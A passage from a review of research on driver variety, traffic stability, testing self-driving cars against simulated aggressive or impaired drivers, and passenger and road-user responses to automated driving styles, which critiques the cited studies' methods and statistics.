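where k is how strongly a driver's acceleration responds to the gap. For three average drivers, the left side is 1.5² = 2.25. The three different drivers have the same mean but a variance of 0.33, which brings the left side to 2.58. Identical drivers would need a time gap of 1.6 seconds to reach that value, and the lane would then carry fewer cars. In this model, a simulator full of average drivers therefore makes traffic look less stable than it is.

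In the best arrangement, one "buffer" car keeps a very large gap and all the others follow as closely as the rules allow. Suppose 20 identical cars each need a time gap of 1.5 seconds to be stable, and the minimum allowed is 1.0 second. Nineteen cars at 1.0 second and one at 5.1 seconds meet the same stability condition, with a mean gap of only 1.2 seconds. On a ring road, where the number of cars is fixed, everyone can then drive about 24% faster.

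Korbmacher and Tordeux also tested the idea by simulating 20 cars on a 201-metre ring. With the intelligent driver model, the highest stable flow rose by more than 40% for some realistic settings. In another car-following model, the gain was largest when the buffer car kept three to five times the normal time gap, and larger gaps made the traffic unstable again.

This plan is for cooperating cars, though, and doesn't describe how people drive. A gap of 5.1 seconds at motorway speed is more than 125 metres long, and Korbmacher and Tordeux expect drivers in other lanes to cut into it. In the simulations of *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026), human drivers would cut into a 12-metre gap in front of a cooperative automated car, but wanted 23 metres in front of another human. With half the cars automated, capacity fell from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles per hour. It rose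 above the all-human level only when more than 85% were automated. Giving every automated car the same polite style can therefore reduce capacity while many people still drive themselves.

Not every kind of variety helps. If drivers differ in how strongly they respond to the gap, the k in the condition becomes a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to drivers who respond weakly. Two drivers with values of 0.5 and 1.5 have an ordinary mean of 1 but a harmonic mean of 0.75, so the threshold rises from 2 to 2.67. When drivers also respond to the speed of the car ahead, the effect of this variety depends on which traits occur together in the same driver.

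In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 25 people drove in single file along a straight road in Hefei, China. Small disturbances faded as they passed down the line. When the researchers simulated a line of cars with identical adaptive cruise control, using a model calibrated on a commercial system, small disturbances grew into stop-and-go waves. At nearly the same mean speed of 28 km/h, the standard deviation of speed was 5.9 km/h for the people and 31.4 km/h for the cruise control. Across four scenarios, the simulated cars used 2.7 to 5.0 times as much fuel as the cars driven by people.

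Zhou and colleagues trace the difference to how people vary their headways. In repeated runs by 11 other drivers, most headways clustered around a typical value, with a long tail of much larger ones. Above about 24 km/h, the largest gaps grew faster than speed. A model with one average headway leaves out these large gaps, which let a driver absorb a slowdown ahead without braking hard, so the next driver may not notice it.

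The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate variety, because people and cruise controls also follow different rules. A fairer test would add a line of cars whose cruise controls have different settings. The fuel figures are also doubtful. In three of the four scenarios, the typical acceleration of the simulated cars was above 6 metres per second squared, as hard as emergency braking, although the controller was limited to 3. Zhou and colleagues warn against applying the figures to all cruise controls. Human drivers do not always damp waves. Korbmacher and Tordeux cite several experiments, beginning with one on a circular track in 2008, in which people produced stop-and-go waves without any outside cause.

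Yao reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that variety harms traffic flow but aggressiveness itself does not. In a simulation of 20 cars, drivers switched between the six patterns described earlier, such as "speed up" and "fall behind", with probabilities taken from real recordings. Gaps and speeds were steady when every driver stayed close to the common probabilities, but speeds became chaotic when drivers strayed far from them. However, straying mainly made each driver less predictable from one moment to the next. In one run, a follower began to speed up although the car ahead was holding its speed, which drivers with different but steady habits would not do.

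*Investigation on car-following heterogeneity and its impacts on traffic safety and sustainability* reports that, in simulations of 66 mixes of driving styles, more aggressive driving was associated with more safety problems and greater environmental harm.

Both random behaviour and steady differences between drivers can produce stop-and-go waves. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) describes traffic that stays smooth under small disturbances but settles into stop-and-go motion when the disturbances exceed a threshold. In *Formalizing the heterogeneity of the vehicle-driver system to reproduce traffic oscillations*, a mixture of timid drivers, aggressive drivers and different vehicles produces realistic waves without added randomness.

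Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several kinds of difference between drivers. Larger gaps in front of some cars can absorb a traffic wave, while weak responses, slow acceleration and erratic changes of behaviour strengthen it. A model with only average drivers leaves out all of these differences, so it can make traffic look either smoother or less smooth than it is. In practice, simulated traffic tends to be too smooth. *sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of traffic-control programs for the simulator SUMO, warns that simulating identical drivers hides disturbances and losses of capacity. It recommends at least five behaviour groups for each type of vehicle, with slightly more assertive drivers on the slip roads. This advice is based on practical experience, not a controlled comparison.

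### Testing a car among difficult drivers

*Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes HDSim, a system that surrounds a self-driving car under test with simulated drivers of different styles. HDSim builds each style from three layers: a lasting personality (normal, aggressive or cautious), a physical state (normal, drunk or fatigued) and a level of attention (normal or distracted).

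A language model turns the chosen combination into a short description of the driver, and then into rules for distorting what that driver perceives. The software that drives the simulated car stays the same. An aggressive driver sees the car in front as further away than it is, and so follows too closely. A drunk driver may see straight lane markings as curved. HDSim updates the physical state periodically and triggers lapses of attention at random, so one driver's behaviour also changes during a trip.

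Li and colleagues ran the tests in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with 30 surrounding cars on ten routes, each repeated three times. In the baseline, all 30 drivers were normal. InterFuser, the main driving model they tested, had a perfect driving score of 100 in the baseline. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| The 30 surrounding drivers | Fall in InterFuser's driving score |
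|---|---|
| All cautious | 21.9% |
| All aggressive | 54.5% |
| All cautious and distracted | 48.3% |
| All fatigued and distracted | 60.0% |
| All aggressive and drunk | 64.7% |
| Ten cautious and distracted, ten fatigued and distracted, ten aggressive and drunk | 36.9% |

The scores of five other driving models also fell in the harder traffic, by 22% to 68%, so normal traffic is too easy a test. InterFuser's score fell by a fifth even when all the traffic was cautious, so aggression is not the only difficulty.

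The mixed traffic was easier for InterFuser than traffic with any one of the three driving styles alone, so the results do not show that variety itself makes a test harder. Li and colleagues suggest that conflicting styles partly cancel each other out. A developer looking for failures might therefore learn more from several populations, each with a single unpleasant style, than from one realistic mixture. A realistic mixture is still needed to estimate how often the failures would happen on a real road.

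The paper's main result is that HDSim exposes up to 68% more failures, but its tables contain only driving scores, not counts of failures. The 68% probably comes from the largest drop in score, 67.6%, for a model called AIM in aggressive traffic. A drop of that size doesn't mean there were 68% more failures. Some of the crashes are also hard to blame on the car under test. In one example, it brakes abruptly and a fatigued driver hits it from behind.

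To check whether the styles were realistic, Li and colleagues asked five people to label 3,901 real trajectories by style and trained classifiers on the labels. They then compared HDSim with CARLA's own style settings and with ProSim, a simulator that takes written instructions, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%. HDSim reproduced aggressive driving much more convincingly than distracted driving. For aggressive drivers, it scored 97.8%, compared with 86.5% for ProSim and 82.6% for CARLA. For distracted drivers, it scored only 45.0%, though ProSim scored zero.

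### How a neural network averages two good choices

An automated car can end up imitating an average driver even if nobody intended it to. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the lane. Half the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre, and the other half 1.5 metres to the right. A network must output a single position, and its training penalises the squared distance between that position and the recorded driver's.

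If the network always goes left, the penalty is zero for half the recordings and 3² = 9 for the other half, which averages 4.5. If it goes straight ahead, the penalty is always 1.5² = 2.25, so training favours the path into the obstacle. Even if 60% of drivers go left, the path with the lowest average penalty is only 30 centimetres left of centre, so the problem remains.

*Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) calls this mode averaging and describes it as a fundamental limitation of planners trained to predict a path in this way. Averaging is dangerous only when the choices in between are bad. A headway between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds is usually fine. But if half the drivers stop at an amber light and half drive on, a car that averages the two enters the junction at half speed.

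A network averages only over differences that its inputs don't capture. If the inputs show that the car is already moving left, the network can learn to keep left. They rarely show what kind of person was driving, so the network averages away differences between people. Kujanpää and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict changes of speed in the NGSIM recordings. Its inputs were the car's speed, the gap and the speed difference, with nothing about the driver. After 20,000 rounds of training, it still predicted poorly, even on its training data. The lack of information about the driver may be one reason, though they acknowledge that noise in the recordings is another possible reason.

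### Several possible paths, but not a consistent driver

The usual remedy is to have the network produce several possible paths. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) lists several ways to do this. One model, VADv2, assigns a probability to each path in a fixed collection. In the obstacle example, it could give the left and right paths a probability of about half each and the middle path almost zero. Other models, such as DiffusionDrive, turn random noise into a plausible path, so one sample of noise can produce a path to the left and another a path to the right. With either method, the car follows one complete path instead of a blend of several.

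Another approach separates the path from the speed, as in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026). If two drivers take the same bend at 5 and 10 metres per second, after two seconds one has travelled 10 metres along the curve and the other 20. Averaging their positions gives a point inside the bend, where neither drove. If the network predicts points at fixed distances along the road instead of at fixed times, both drivers supply the same path and differ only in speed. This makes steering easier to learn, but does not by itself determine whether the car should go left or right.

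According to *How Many Futures Are Enough?* (2026), models now routinely produce several paths, but the paths often overlap. Ten paths may differ by a few centimetres and all pass on the left. A model that produces many paths has therefore not necessarily learned the variety of human choices.

Even a good set of candidate paths does not give a car a driving style. If the car always takes the most probable path, it imitates the most common driver instead of the average one. Where 60% of people would wait for a larger gap, it always waits and never does what the other 40% would do. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, it reproduces the variety, but it may wait at one junction and push in at the next.

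*MeanFuser* (2026) comes closer to a style setting. The model draws its noise from several sources, and in one scene the planned speed rose from 3.45 to 9.11 metres per second as the source changed. The paper presents this as a shift from conservative to aggressive driving. But the example covers a single scene, and a source would represent a style only if it also produced comparatively slow or fast driving in other scenes.

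Kujanpää and colleagues therefore treat diversity and consistency as separate problems, and argue that the parameters expressing a style should belong to a particular driver. Suppose a car switched every few seconds among the headways of the three motorway drivers: 0.8, 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. It would match the population at any instant, but over an hour it would average 1.5 seconds like every other car of its kind, and its passengers would feel it repeatedly surge forward and drop back.

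## Do passengers want a car that drives as they do?

If engineers don't model an automated car on the average driver, the obvious alternative is to model it on the person sitting in it. But being driven is different from driving, because a passenger has no brake pedal and can't know what the car is about to do. A gap that feels ample to a driver may therefore feel short to a passenger.

Researchers have used several measures to find out what passengers want. Comfort is how a ride feels while it lasts. Trust is being willing to depend on the car when something could go wrong. Stated preference is what people say they would choose, and actual use is whether they ride in the car, or leave the automation on, when they aren't being surveyed. A commuter might find an automated car comfortable and trustworthy but still switch off the automation because it drives too slowly.

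### Riding with one's own driving in disguise

Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Fifteen students first drove about 15 kilometres, through 14 planned situations, in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals at a table in front of a projection screen. On a later day they came back as passengers, and the simulated car handled four test tasks in four styles. One was aggressive, one was defensive, one was another participant's, and one was a replay of the student's own driving.

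Two of the tasks were on an expressway, where a slow car ahead forced a lane change and the simulated car then merged back. The others were a left turn at a traffic light and a right turn on green.

The students did not know that their own driving was among the four styles. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from their struggles with the simulator's brakes and steering, so the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, reordered the tasks and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble. They gave each style a defensiveness score by averaging features such as headway, distance during a lane change and speed in a turn. Thirteen of the 15 students scored between the aggressive and the defensive car.

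After each task, the students rated all four styles for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one task. On average, they preferred a style more defensive than their own (p = .0121), though the test statistic implies a modest shift, about a third of a standard deviation. The p-value is also lower than it should be, because the test treats some 60 choices as independent, although they came from only 15 people.

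The students were poor at recognising their own driving style. Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% of them failed to pick it out from four options, where random guessing would fail 75% of the time. The style they believed was theirs correlated at .40 with their actual style, but at .86 with the style they preferred. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

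That may be right, but the correlation of .86 could have another explanation. The students may have liked a ride first and then decided that it was how they drive, since most people think well of their own driving. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. If students' beliefs about their own driving were the only link between actual and preferred style, the two would correlate at about .86 × .40 = .34. More aggressive drivers would still tend to prefer somewhat more aggressive cars, but with many exceptions.

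The students' preferences also changed with the task (p = .0101). The shift towards caution was significant only in the left turn and in the expressway task where another car was approaching fast in the lane they needed. In the other expressway task, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Several students had left more room there than even the defensive car did, and some of them disliked this as passengers. After a replay of their own lane change, one complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

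The experiment has other weaknesses. Twelve of the students were between 18 and 24 years old. The simulator did not move, so nobody felt hard braking or a fast turn. This probably made aggressive driving seem milder than it is, so people in a real car might lean further towards the defensive style. The experiment also offered only four styles, and the one a student liked best may be quite different from the one they would have chosen freely.

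### What people ask for

Studies can use much larger samples if people only have to imagine the car. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian surveyed 352 people at Florida Atlantic University and online. They asked respondents how they drive and how a self-driving car should drive, and turned each set of answers into an aggressiveness score from 0 to 1. On the question about typical highway speed, for example, driving more than 5 mph below the limit scores 0, driving close to the limit scores 0.5, and driving more than 5 mph above it scores 1.

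The respondents' own driving scored 0.48 on average, and the car they wanted scored 0.38. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Women wanted a larger reduction (from 0.47 to 0.34) than men did (from 0.50 to 0.44).

Craig and Nojoumian interpret this to mean that people want a car that drives as they do, but less aggressively. The averages fit that interpretation, but their test compares the two sets of scores without pairing each person's answers, so it doesn't show whether the most aggressive drivers also asked for the most aggressive cars. Respondents also differed more in how they wanted an automated car to drive (standard deviation 0.19) than in how they drive themselves (0.15).

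Among respondents who already trusted self-driving cars, the two scores did not differ significantly. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do, which goes too far because a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller group. But the result does raise the possibility that some of the demand for caution comes from distrust and would fade as people came to trust the car.

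Researchers at DLR, the German aerospace centre, let people adjust the car's driving style themselves. In an earlier simulator study, they had defined three presets for motorway driving. The defensive preset kept large distances and accelerated gently, the sporty one allowed livelier acceleration and steering within safety limits, and the relaxed one lay in between. Most participants settled on a stable combination of settings, and many simply chose a preset.

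Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, compared people's own driving with the automated driving they chose. Fourteen people drove a simulated motorway by hand, in a Volkswagen Golf cabin on a moving platform, then rode in automated mode and adjusted its driving style on a screen until it felt comfortable. The automated driving they settled on was slower and smoother than their own, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left longer headways. This held for both conservative and aggressive drivers, although some chose livelier settings than others.

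Not all of this reflects the participants' wishes. Software steers more steadily than a person, so the car would probably have kept closer to the middle of the lane whatever they chose. Shah and colleagues also report that automated preferences were often "inversely related" to manual driving, which would mean that fast drivers wanted slow cars. The method of comparison alone could produce that result. Suppose one person drives at 130 km/h and chooses 110 for the automated car, while another drives at 120 and chooses 100. The average of the four speeds is 115. Both people drive faster than that average and choose a slower speed for the automated car, which looks like an inverse relation even though the faster driver chose the faster car.

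Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, studied this question on a real motorway. They recruited 42 Mercedes-Benz employees who did not work on driver assistance and had each drive an S-Class along a 71-kilometre route near Stuttgart. On the way out, the participants drove as usual. On the way back, they demonstrated how they would like a level 3 car to drive.

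The researchers scored each style from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), combining top speed, typical time gap, the share of time spent less than a second behind the car ahead, and the share spent above the speed limit. Usual driving averaged 0.38 and the demonstration 0.36, not a significant difference (p = .27). Taken alone, this result suggests that people want a car to drive as they do.

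The same people then rode the route as passengers in a second S-Class, which the researchers presented as a level 3 car, although an assistance system did about three quarters of the driving and a safety driver did the rest. The car obeyed every speed limit, never exceeded 130 km/h and averaged 0.18 on the scale, compared with 0.36 for the demonstrations. Even so, 26 of the 42 afterwards chose its style as one they would like, alone or along with others. The other 16 chose only their own style, the style they had demonstrated or something else.

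The demonstrations may therefore be a poor guide to what some people would accept as passengers. Basu and colleagues had already warned that people can easily show how they drive, but perhaps not how they want to be driven. The warning applies to any system that learns a passenger's preferences from that person's own driving.

### Comfort

Comfort depends on physical factors, such as vibration and acceleration, and psychological ones, such as unease about a lorry in the next lane. According to *Comfort in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey of 51 works, most research has concentrated on the physical factors.

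In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues measured comfort and familiarity separately. Twenty-four people rode in the University of Leeds driving simulator, a Jaguar cabin inside a dome that moves to reproduce acceleration. Each ride followed the same simulated route of about five miles through countryside and villages in Bedfordshire. At 24 points, a beep prompted the passengers to rate the driving from −5 to +5. They rated comfort on one day and naturalness on another, and the researchers defined natural driving as the style "closest to your own driving".

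The car drove in three styles. Two were recordings of real people, one defensive and one aggressive. The researchers chose drivers who were typical of their group and whose driving fitted their scores on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the appetite for intense experiences. The third style, called Turner, came from a neural network trained on the driving of ten other people.

| Comparison | Odds ratio, comfort | Odds ratio, naturalness |
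|---|---|---|
| Defensive over aggressive | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Defensive over Turner | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Aggressive over Turner | 1.8 | 2.6 |

An odds ratio of 4.0 means that if the aggressive car had an even chance of being rated above some point on the scale, the defensive car would have a four in five chance. It does not mean that the defensive ride was four times as comfortable. All six differences in the table are statistically significant. In their overall verdicts at the end of each drive, however, passengers found the aggressive car no more comfortable than Turner.

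The difference between comfort and familiarity was clearest among the 11 passengers with a strong appetite for sensation. They found the aggressive style about as natural as the defensive one (odds ratio 1.5, not significant), but they found the defensive style much more comfortable (odds ratio 4.5, slightly higher than the 3.9 among the other 13 passengers). They apparently saw something of themselves in the aggressive style, yet still preferred to be driven defensively. With 11 people this is only suggestive, but it fits what the American students chose.

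The comparison between human and machine is less convincing. Peng and colleagues report that passengers preferred human-like driving to machine-like driving, but Turner, the machine-like controller, had learned from humans too. It planned only one second ahead, had little training data and changed speed often, so passengers may have disliked it because it drove badly. In other work that the Leeds researchers cite, passengers rated a rigid controller that always followed the middle of the lane above more human-like ones.

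The same 24 passengers also drove the route themselves. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues calculated how far the car's driving differed from each passenger's own on every section of road. Passengers found the ride more comfortable and natural when the two were more alike in speed, position in the lane, turning motion and jerk along the road.

Both findings can be true, even though this one seems to contradict the first analysis, where familiar driving was not always comfortable. If most of the passengers drove gently on those roads, a car that drove like them would also be gentle. Similarity can also help in some respects but not others. A passenger may want the car to take a bend at a familiar speed but brake earlier than they do.

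Vasile and colleagues' motorway study has a similar problem. Its defensive car drove much like 23 of the participants and more defensively than the other 19. The first group rated the car's comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the second at 1.83. The researchers take this as support for matching the car to the person. But everyone rode in the same defensive car, so the study did not test whether the other 19 would have been more comfortable in one that drove more like them.

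The difference was also small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and even the less satisfied group was fairly comfortable. Perceived safety was unrelated to the match.

The effect of style on comfort also depends on what happens on the road. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports an experiment in which people continuously rated their comfort in a car that drove either calmly or dynamically, with or without a pedestrian in the scene. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm car but produced the worst discomfort of the experiment in the dynamic one, so a test on an empty road would have missed most of the effect of style.

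### Trust

The clearest evidence that driving style affects trust comes from an online survey. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, Chen, Huang and Zhang (2023) showed 204 Chinese drivers videos of six traffic events, each handled once by a careful automated car and once by an aggressive one. When following another vehicle, for instance, the careful car kept a headway of 1.7 seconds and the aggressive car 0.9 seconds. At a flashing green light, the careful car stopped and the aggressive one drove through.

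The researchers used k-means clustering to sort the viewers into careful and aggressive drivers by how often they reported breaking traffic rules. For viewers who already trusted automated cars, the statistical model gives the following trust scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Viewer | Careful car | Aggressive car |
|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 6.04 | 4.00 |
| Aggressive driver | 5.95 | 4.63 |

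Aggressive drivers were more forgiving of the aggressive car, but they still trusted it 1.3 points less than the careful one. A carmaker that matched the car to these drivers would lose some of their trust. The videos may exaggerate the difference, because viewers saw both versions of each event one after the other and had nothing else to compare. They also felt no acceleration and were in no hurry to arrive.

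Earlier studies disagree on whether matching a car's driving style to its passenger's increases trust. Vasile and colleagues cite two simulator studies in which a style close to the passenger's own increased trust, and two other studies in which style made no difference. In their own experiment, trust in automated systems rose slightly after the ride, from 3.47 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, but the rise did not depend significantly on how closely the car's style resembled the passenger's. Nobody rode in a car that drove aggressively, so the experiment cannot show whether an aggressive style would have reduced trust.

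How people drive may have little to do with their general attitude towards automated cars. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), participants' errors and risk-taking at the wheel did not affect that attitude. Their trust in the car was fairly stable across scenarios, but how much autonomy they would allow it depended heavily on the situation.

### Actual use

None of these experiments followed car owners or taxi passengers to find out whether a different driving style made them use automation more. People in an experiment also ride for free and don't need to get anywhere. Vasile and colleagues point out that cost, availability and ease of use also matter for acceptance, and for many buyers those could easily outweigh details of driving style such as the length of a gap.

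The closest substitute for actual use is reliance, meaning whether people let the car carry on or intervene. In one of the simulator studies that favoured matching, researchers measured how passengers pressed the accelerator and brake when they disliked the driving. This is more informative than a questionnaire because passengers act on their dissatisfaction, although they still do so in a laboratory.

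*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) cites a finding that defensive drivers were better than aggressive drivers at relying on an automated car when it was reliable and stepping in when it was not. In a level 2 car, which needs a supervisor, this matters more than how much people like the car's driving style. A style that people like so much that they stop watching the road would be a bad choice.

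### Age, motion sickness and getting used to the car

Copying the owner could work especially badly for older people. They may have driving habits that compensate for slower reactions, and an automated car does not need those habits. *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar style, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred a style faster than their own.

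The other results on age are inconsistent. Among the studies that Vasile and colleagues review, one found that younger drivers preferred a defensive car and rejected their own style most strongly. In another, older drivers preferred their own style, but the alternative was a more aggressive one. People's preferences depend partly on the alternatives researchers offer them, and age alone is not a good basis for choosing a car's settings.

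Peng and colleagues drove 27 people aged over 60 around Delft in a van for about 20 minutes. The passengers believed the van was automated, but a driver sat hidden behind a screen, with instructions to brake gently and keep large distances. In interviews, most passengers described the ride as smooth, cautious and human-like, and many compared it with their own driving. One found the van too cautious, and another thought it did not look far enough ahead. The interviews show that older passengers can be comfortable with a cautious style on real roads, but these passengers had no second style to compare it with.

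None of these experiments set out to measure motion sickness. The Leeds researchers recruited only people who did not suffer from it severely, and the American students used a simulator that did not move. The second Leeds paper cites an experiment in which stronger accelerations caused more discomfort and sideways motion was the least comfortable, but its participants kept their eyes closed, and discomfort is not the same as nausea. A gentle style is still a sensible guess for passengers who get carsick, especially in bends.

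People do get used to being driven, at least for a while. Many of the passengers in Delft felt uneasy at first but became more comfortable during the ride. Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, tested whether such an effect lasts. In Chemnitz, 28 people aged 20 to 72 took two simulated rides, one through city traffic and one that repeatedly came close behind a lorry. They pressed a hand-held lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt. A year later, they repeated both rides.

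The city ride was identical both times, and average discomfort had hardly changed after a year, so one successful ride had not made people more comfortable. Someone who rides in an automated car every day might still become more comfortable, and the researchers expect repeated good experience to help. If so, a cautious setting that suits a new owner could feel slow after a few months.

### One cautious style or personal settings?

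There is a good case for giving everyone the same cautious car. When researchers offered people a gentle car and an aggressive one, even aggressive drivers usually preferred the gentle one. Most of the studies that Vasile and colleagues review had similar results. Two found that defensive and aggressive drivers alike preferred a defensive style, and three on motorway lane changes also found a preference for defensive driving. Only one found that people preferred their own style overall. In Leeds, passengers also agreed more closely about the defensive car than about the others. They split into two groups over how natural the aggressive car felt and over Turner in general.

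But most of these experiments compare a clearly cautious car with a clearly aggressive one. Even if everybody prefers a headway of 1.7 seconds to one of 0.9, some might like 1.3 best and others 2.2. The experiments show that people dislike harsh driving, but not that they agree on a single style.

The study in Chemnitz gives the best evidence that passengers really differ. The same situations left some people untroubled and others very uncomfortable. People who reported more discomfort than others on the first occasion tended to do so again a year later, with a correlation of .71 for the city rides and .82 for the lorry rides. Part of this stability may come from habits in using the lever, since seven people never pressed it in the first city ride and four of them didn't press it in the second either. Still, passing moods are unlikely to explain correlations this high over a year.

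A person's own driving predicts these differences poorly. In Chemnitz, people who described their driving as more offensive reported slightly less discomfort, but the correlations were weak (between −.03 and −.28) and none was significant. Initial trust in automation was a better predictor, with correlations as strong as −.53. Beggiato and colleagues recommend either letting passengers choose a driving profile or having the car react to signs of discomfort during the ride.

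A single setting that runs from defensive to sporty might also fail to address what bothers people. On the German motorway, the participants who did not choose the automated car's style gave it lower comfort ratings for its choice of lane, its response to speed limits and its path through curves. Someone who is annoyed that the car stays in the wrong lane will not be happier if it follows the car ahead more closely. The right setting can change with the trip. One passenger in Delft wanted a relaxed ride on holiday but a faster one when late for an appointment, and mentioned driving through an amber light.

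Suppose that, when driving themselves, Anna follows one second behind the car ahead and Ben follows two seconds behind. A car that copied its owner would keep those gaps, but the evidence is mostly against giving Anna her usual one second. A single cautious car might keep two seconds for both. A car that toned down each person's habits might keep 1.6 seconds for Anna and 2.2 for Ben. Most of the experiments report a shift in the average, which fits either of the last two designs. To tell them apart, researchers would need to let many people choose freely from a wide range of gaps and see whether those who follow closely when driving still pick shorter gaps than those who don't.

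Existing evidence suggests this order partly holds, since aggressive drivers were more forgiving of an aggressive car. That supports a cautious default with some adjustment within safe limits much more than it supports recording Anna's driving and having the car copy it. She would probably get a better result by correcting the car while riding in it.

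## Does it help other road users if automated cars drive like people?

The driver in front of Anna's car and the cyclist it overtakes can't choose its settings, but they have to predict what it will do next, often within a second or two. People base these predictions on their experience of other drivers. This is the main argument for human-like driving, and the reason Zhang and colleagues expect such driving to make the road safer.

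Suppose an automated car slows down shortly before a side road, only because a parked van is blocking its sensors' view. The driver behind expects it to turn and starts to pull out around it, and a pedestrian at the kerb steps forward. The car then speeds up again, having misled them both without breaking any rule.

Too much caution could cause the same kind of confusion. *Predicting people's driving personalities*, a 2019 research announcement from MIT CSAIL, describes self-driving cars as so cautious at four-way stops that they frustrate other drivers, who also find them hard to understand. It suggests this may be why most incidents involving such cars were rear-end crashes caused by impatient drivers.

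### Crashes from behind

A high share of rear-end crashes does not show that other drivers hit automated cars unusually often. Human drivers as a group are in front in half of their two-car rear-end crashes, because each crash has one car in front and one behind. If an automated car almost never runs into anyone, it will be in front in nearly all its rear-end crashes, even if other drivers don't find it confusing.

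The rate per mile is more informative. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) calculated it for Waymo's driverless cars from crash reports that US law requires. The researchers used each incident's description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, then compared the results with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

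If human drivers hit the car in front 100 times and were hit from behind 100 times, Waymo's cars would hit the car in front 9 times and be hit from behind 60 times over the same distance. Waymo's cars would be the ones hit in 87% of their rear-end crashes, despite having fewer crashes of both kinds than human drivers.

These figures are evidence against the idea that driverless cars cause crashes by confusing the drivers behind them. Some confusion may still occur, because the rate of crashes from behind fell by less than the 68% for crashes overall. But the driver behind mostly controls whether a rear-end crash happens, so even a car that was perfectly easy to predict could not prevent them all. The comparison also depends on the researchers' judgement of which minor bumps to count, and covers only one company's cars.

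### Following an automated car

Crashes are rare, so researchers also study how people follow automated cars in ordinary traffic. In most field studies, drivers leave less room behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones, which suggests that automated cars don't make them nervous. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews this work, including an experiment in which people felt more comfortable behind Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt and kept shorter headways. Other studies also found shorter headways, along with steadier speeds and longer times to collision.

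A driver can follow a very steady car at a shorter headway and still have a longer time to collision, because they rarely close in on it quickly. Lu, Tan and Zhang, in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, found this mechanism in Waymo's recordings, where people drove more steadily behind the automated car mainly because its own speed varied less. By their measures, however, following the automated car was no safer than following a human driver.

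This benefit does not come from driving like a person. The automated car is easier to follow because it is steadier than most people.

Average headways can shorten even when drivers keep the same habits. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* distinguishes a change in how people follow from a change in which vehicles they follow. Suppose someone keeps 1.4 seconds behind cars and 2.0 seconds behind lorries. If the share of lorries ahead of them falls from a half to a sixth, their average headway falls from 1.7 to 1.5 seconds. *Beyond behavioural change* used recordings from Lyft's automated cars to test three explanations for the shorter headways, and found that all three contributed. It also found that homogeneous, stable driving was important for making the shorter headways reliable.

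It may also matter whether an automated car takes the interests of the driver behind into account. In preliminary results from *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021), people followed an "altruistic" automated car, which did this, much more closely than an "egoistic" one. The paper interprets the smaller gap as a sign of trust and comfort. That is plausible, but a driver following at a headway of 0.8 seconds has only that long to react if the car in front brakes hard, even if they trust it.

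People may also pick up habits from the automated cars around them. In the simulator experiment in *Driver behavioural adaptations*, participants drove the same route three times with different shares of automated cars. These cars kept shorter headways than the simulated human drivers and held their speed more strictly. When there were more of them, participants also followed more closely, and their speed varied less and stayed nearer the limit. An automated car that copied human tailgating might therefore encourage people to tailgate more.

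In a web-based experiment with 36 drivers, described in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022), aggressive and moderate drivers reported more anxiety and less comfort with an automated car than with a human driver, and were more likely to choose an aggressive response. According to one of the field studies in the 2024 review, reactions depend on people's trust in the technology and not on how the car drives. If so, a more human style would do little to reassure a driver who knows that the car is automated.

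In the survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, pedestrians also generally described themselves as more cautious in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. The exception was one scenario where the researchers suggest people may have counted on the automated vehicle to obey the rules more strictly.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

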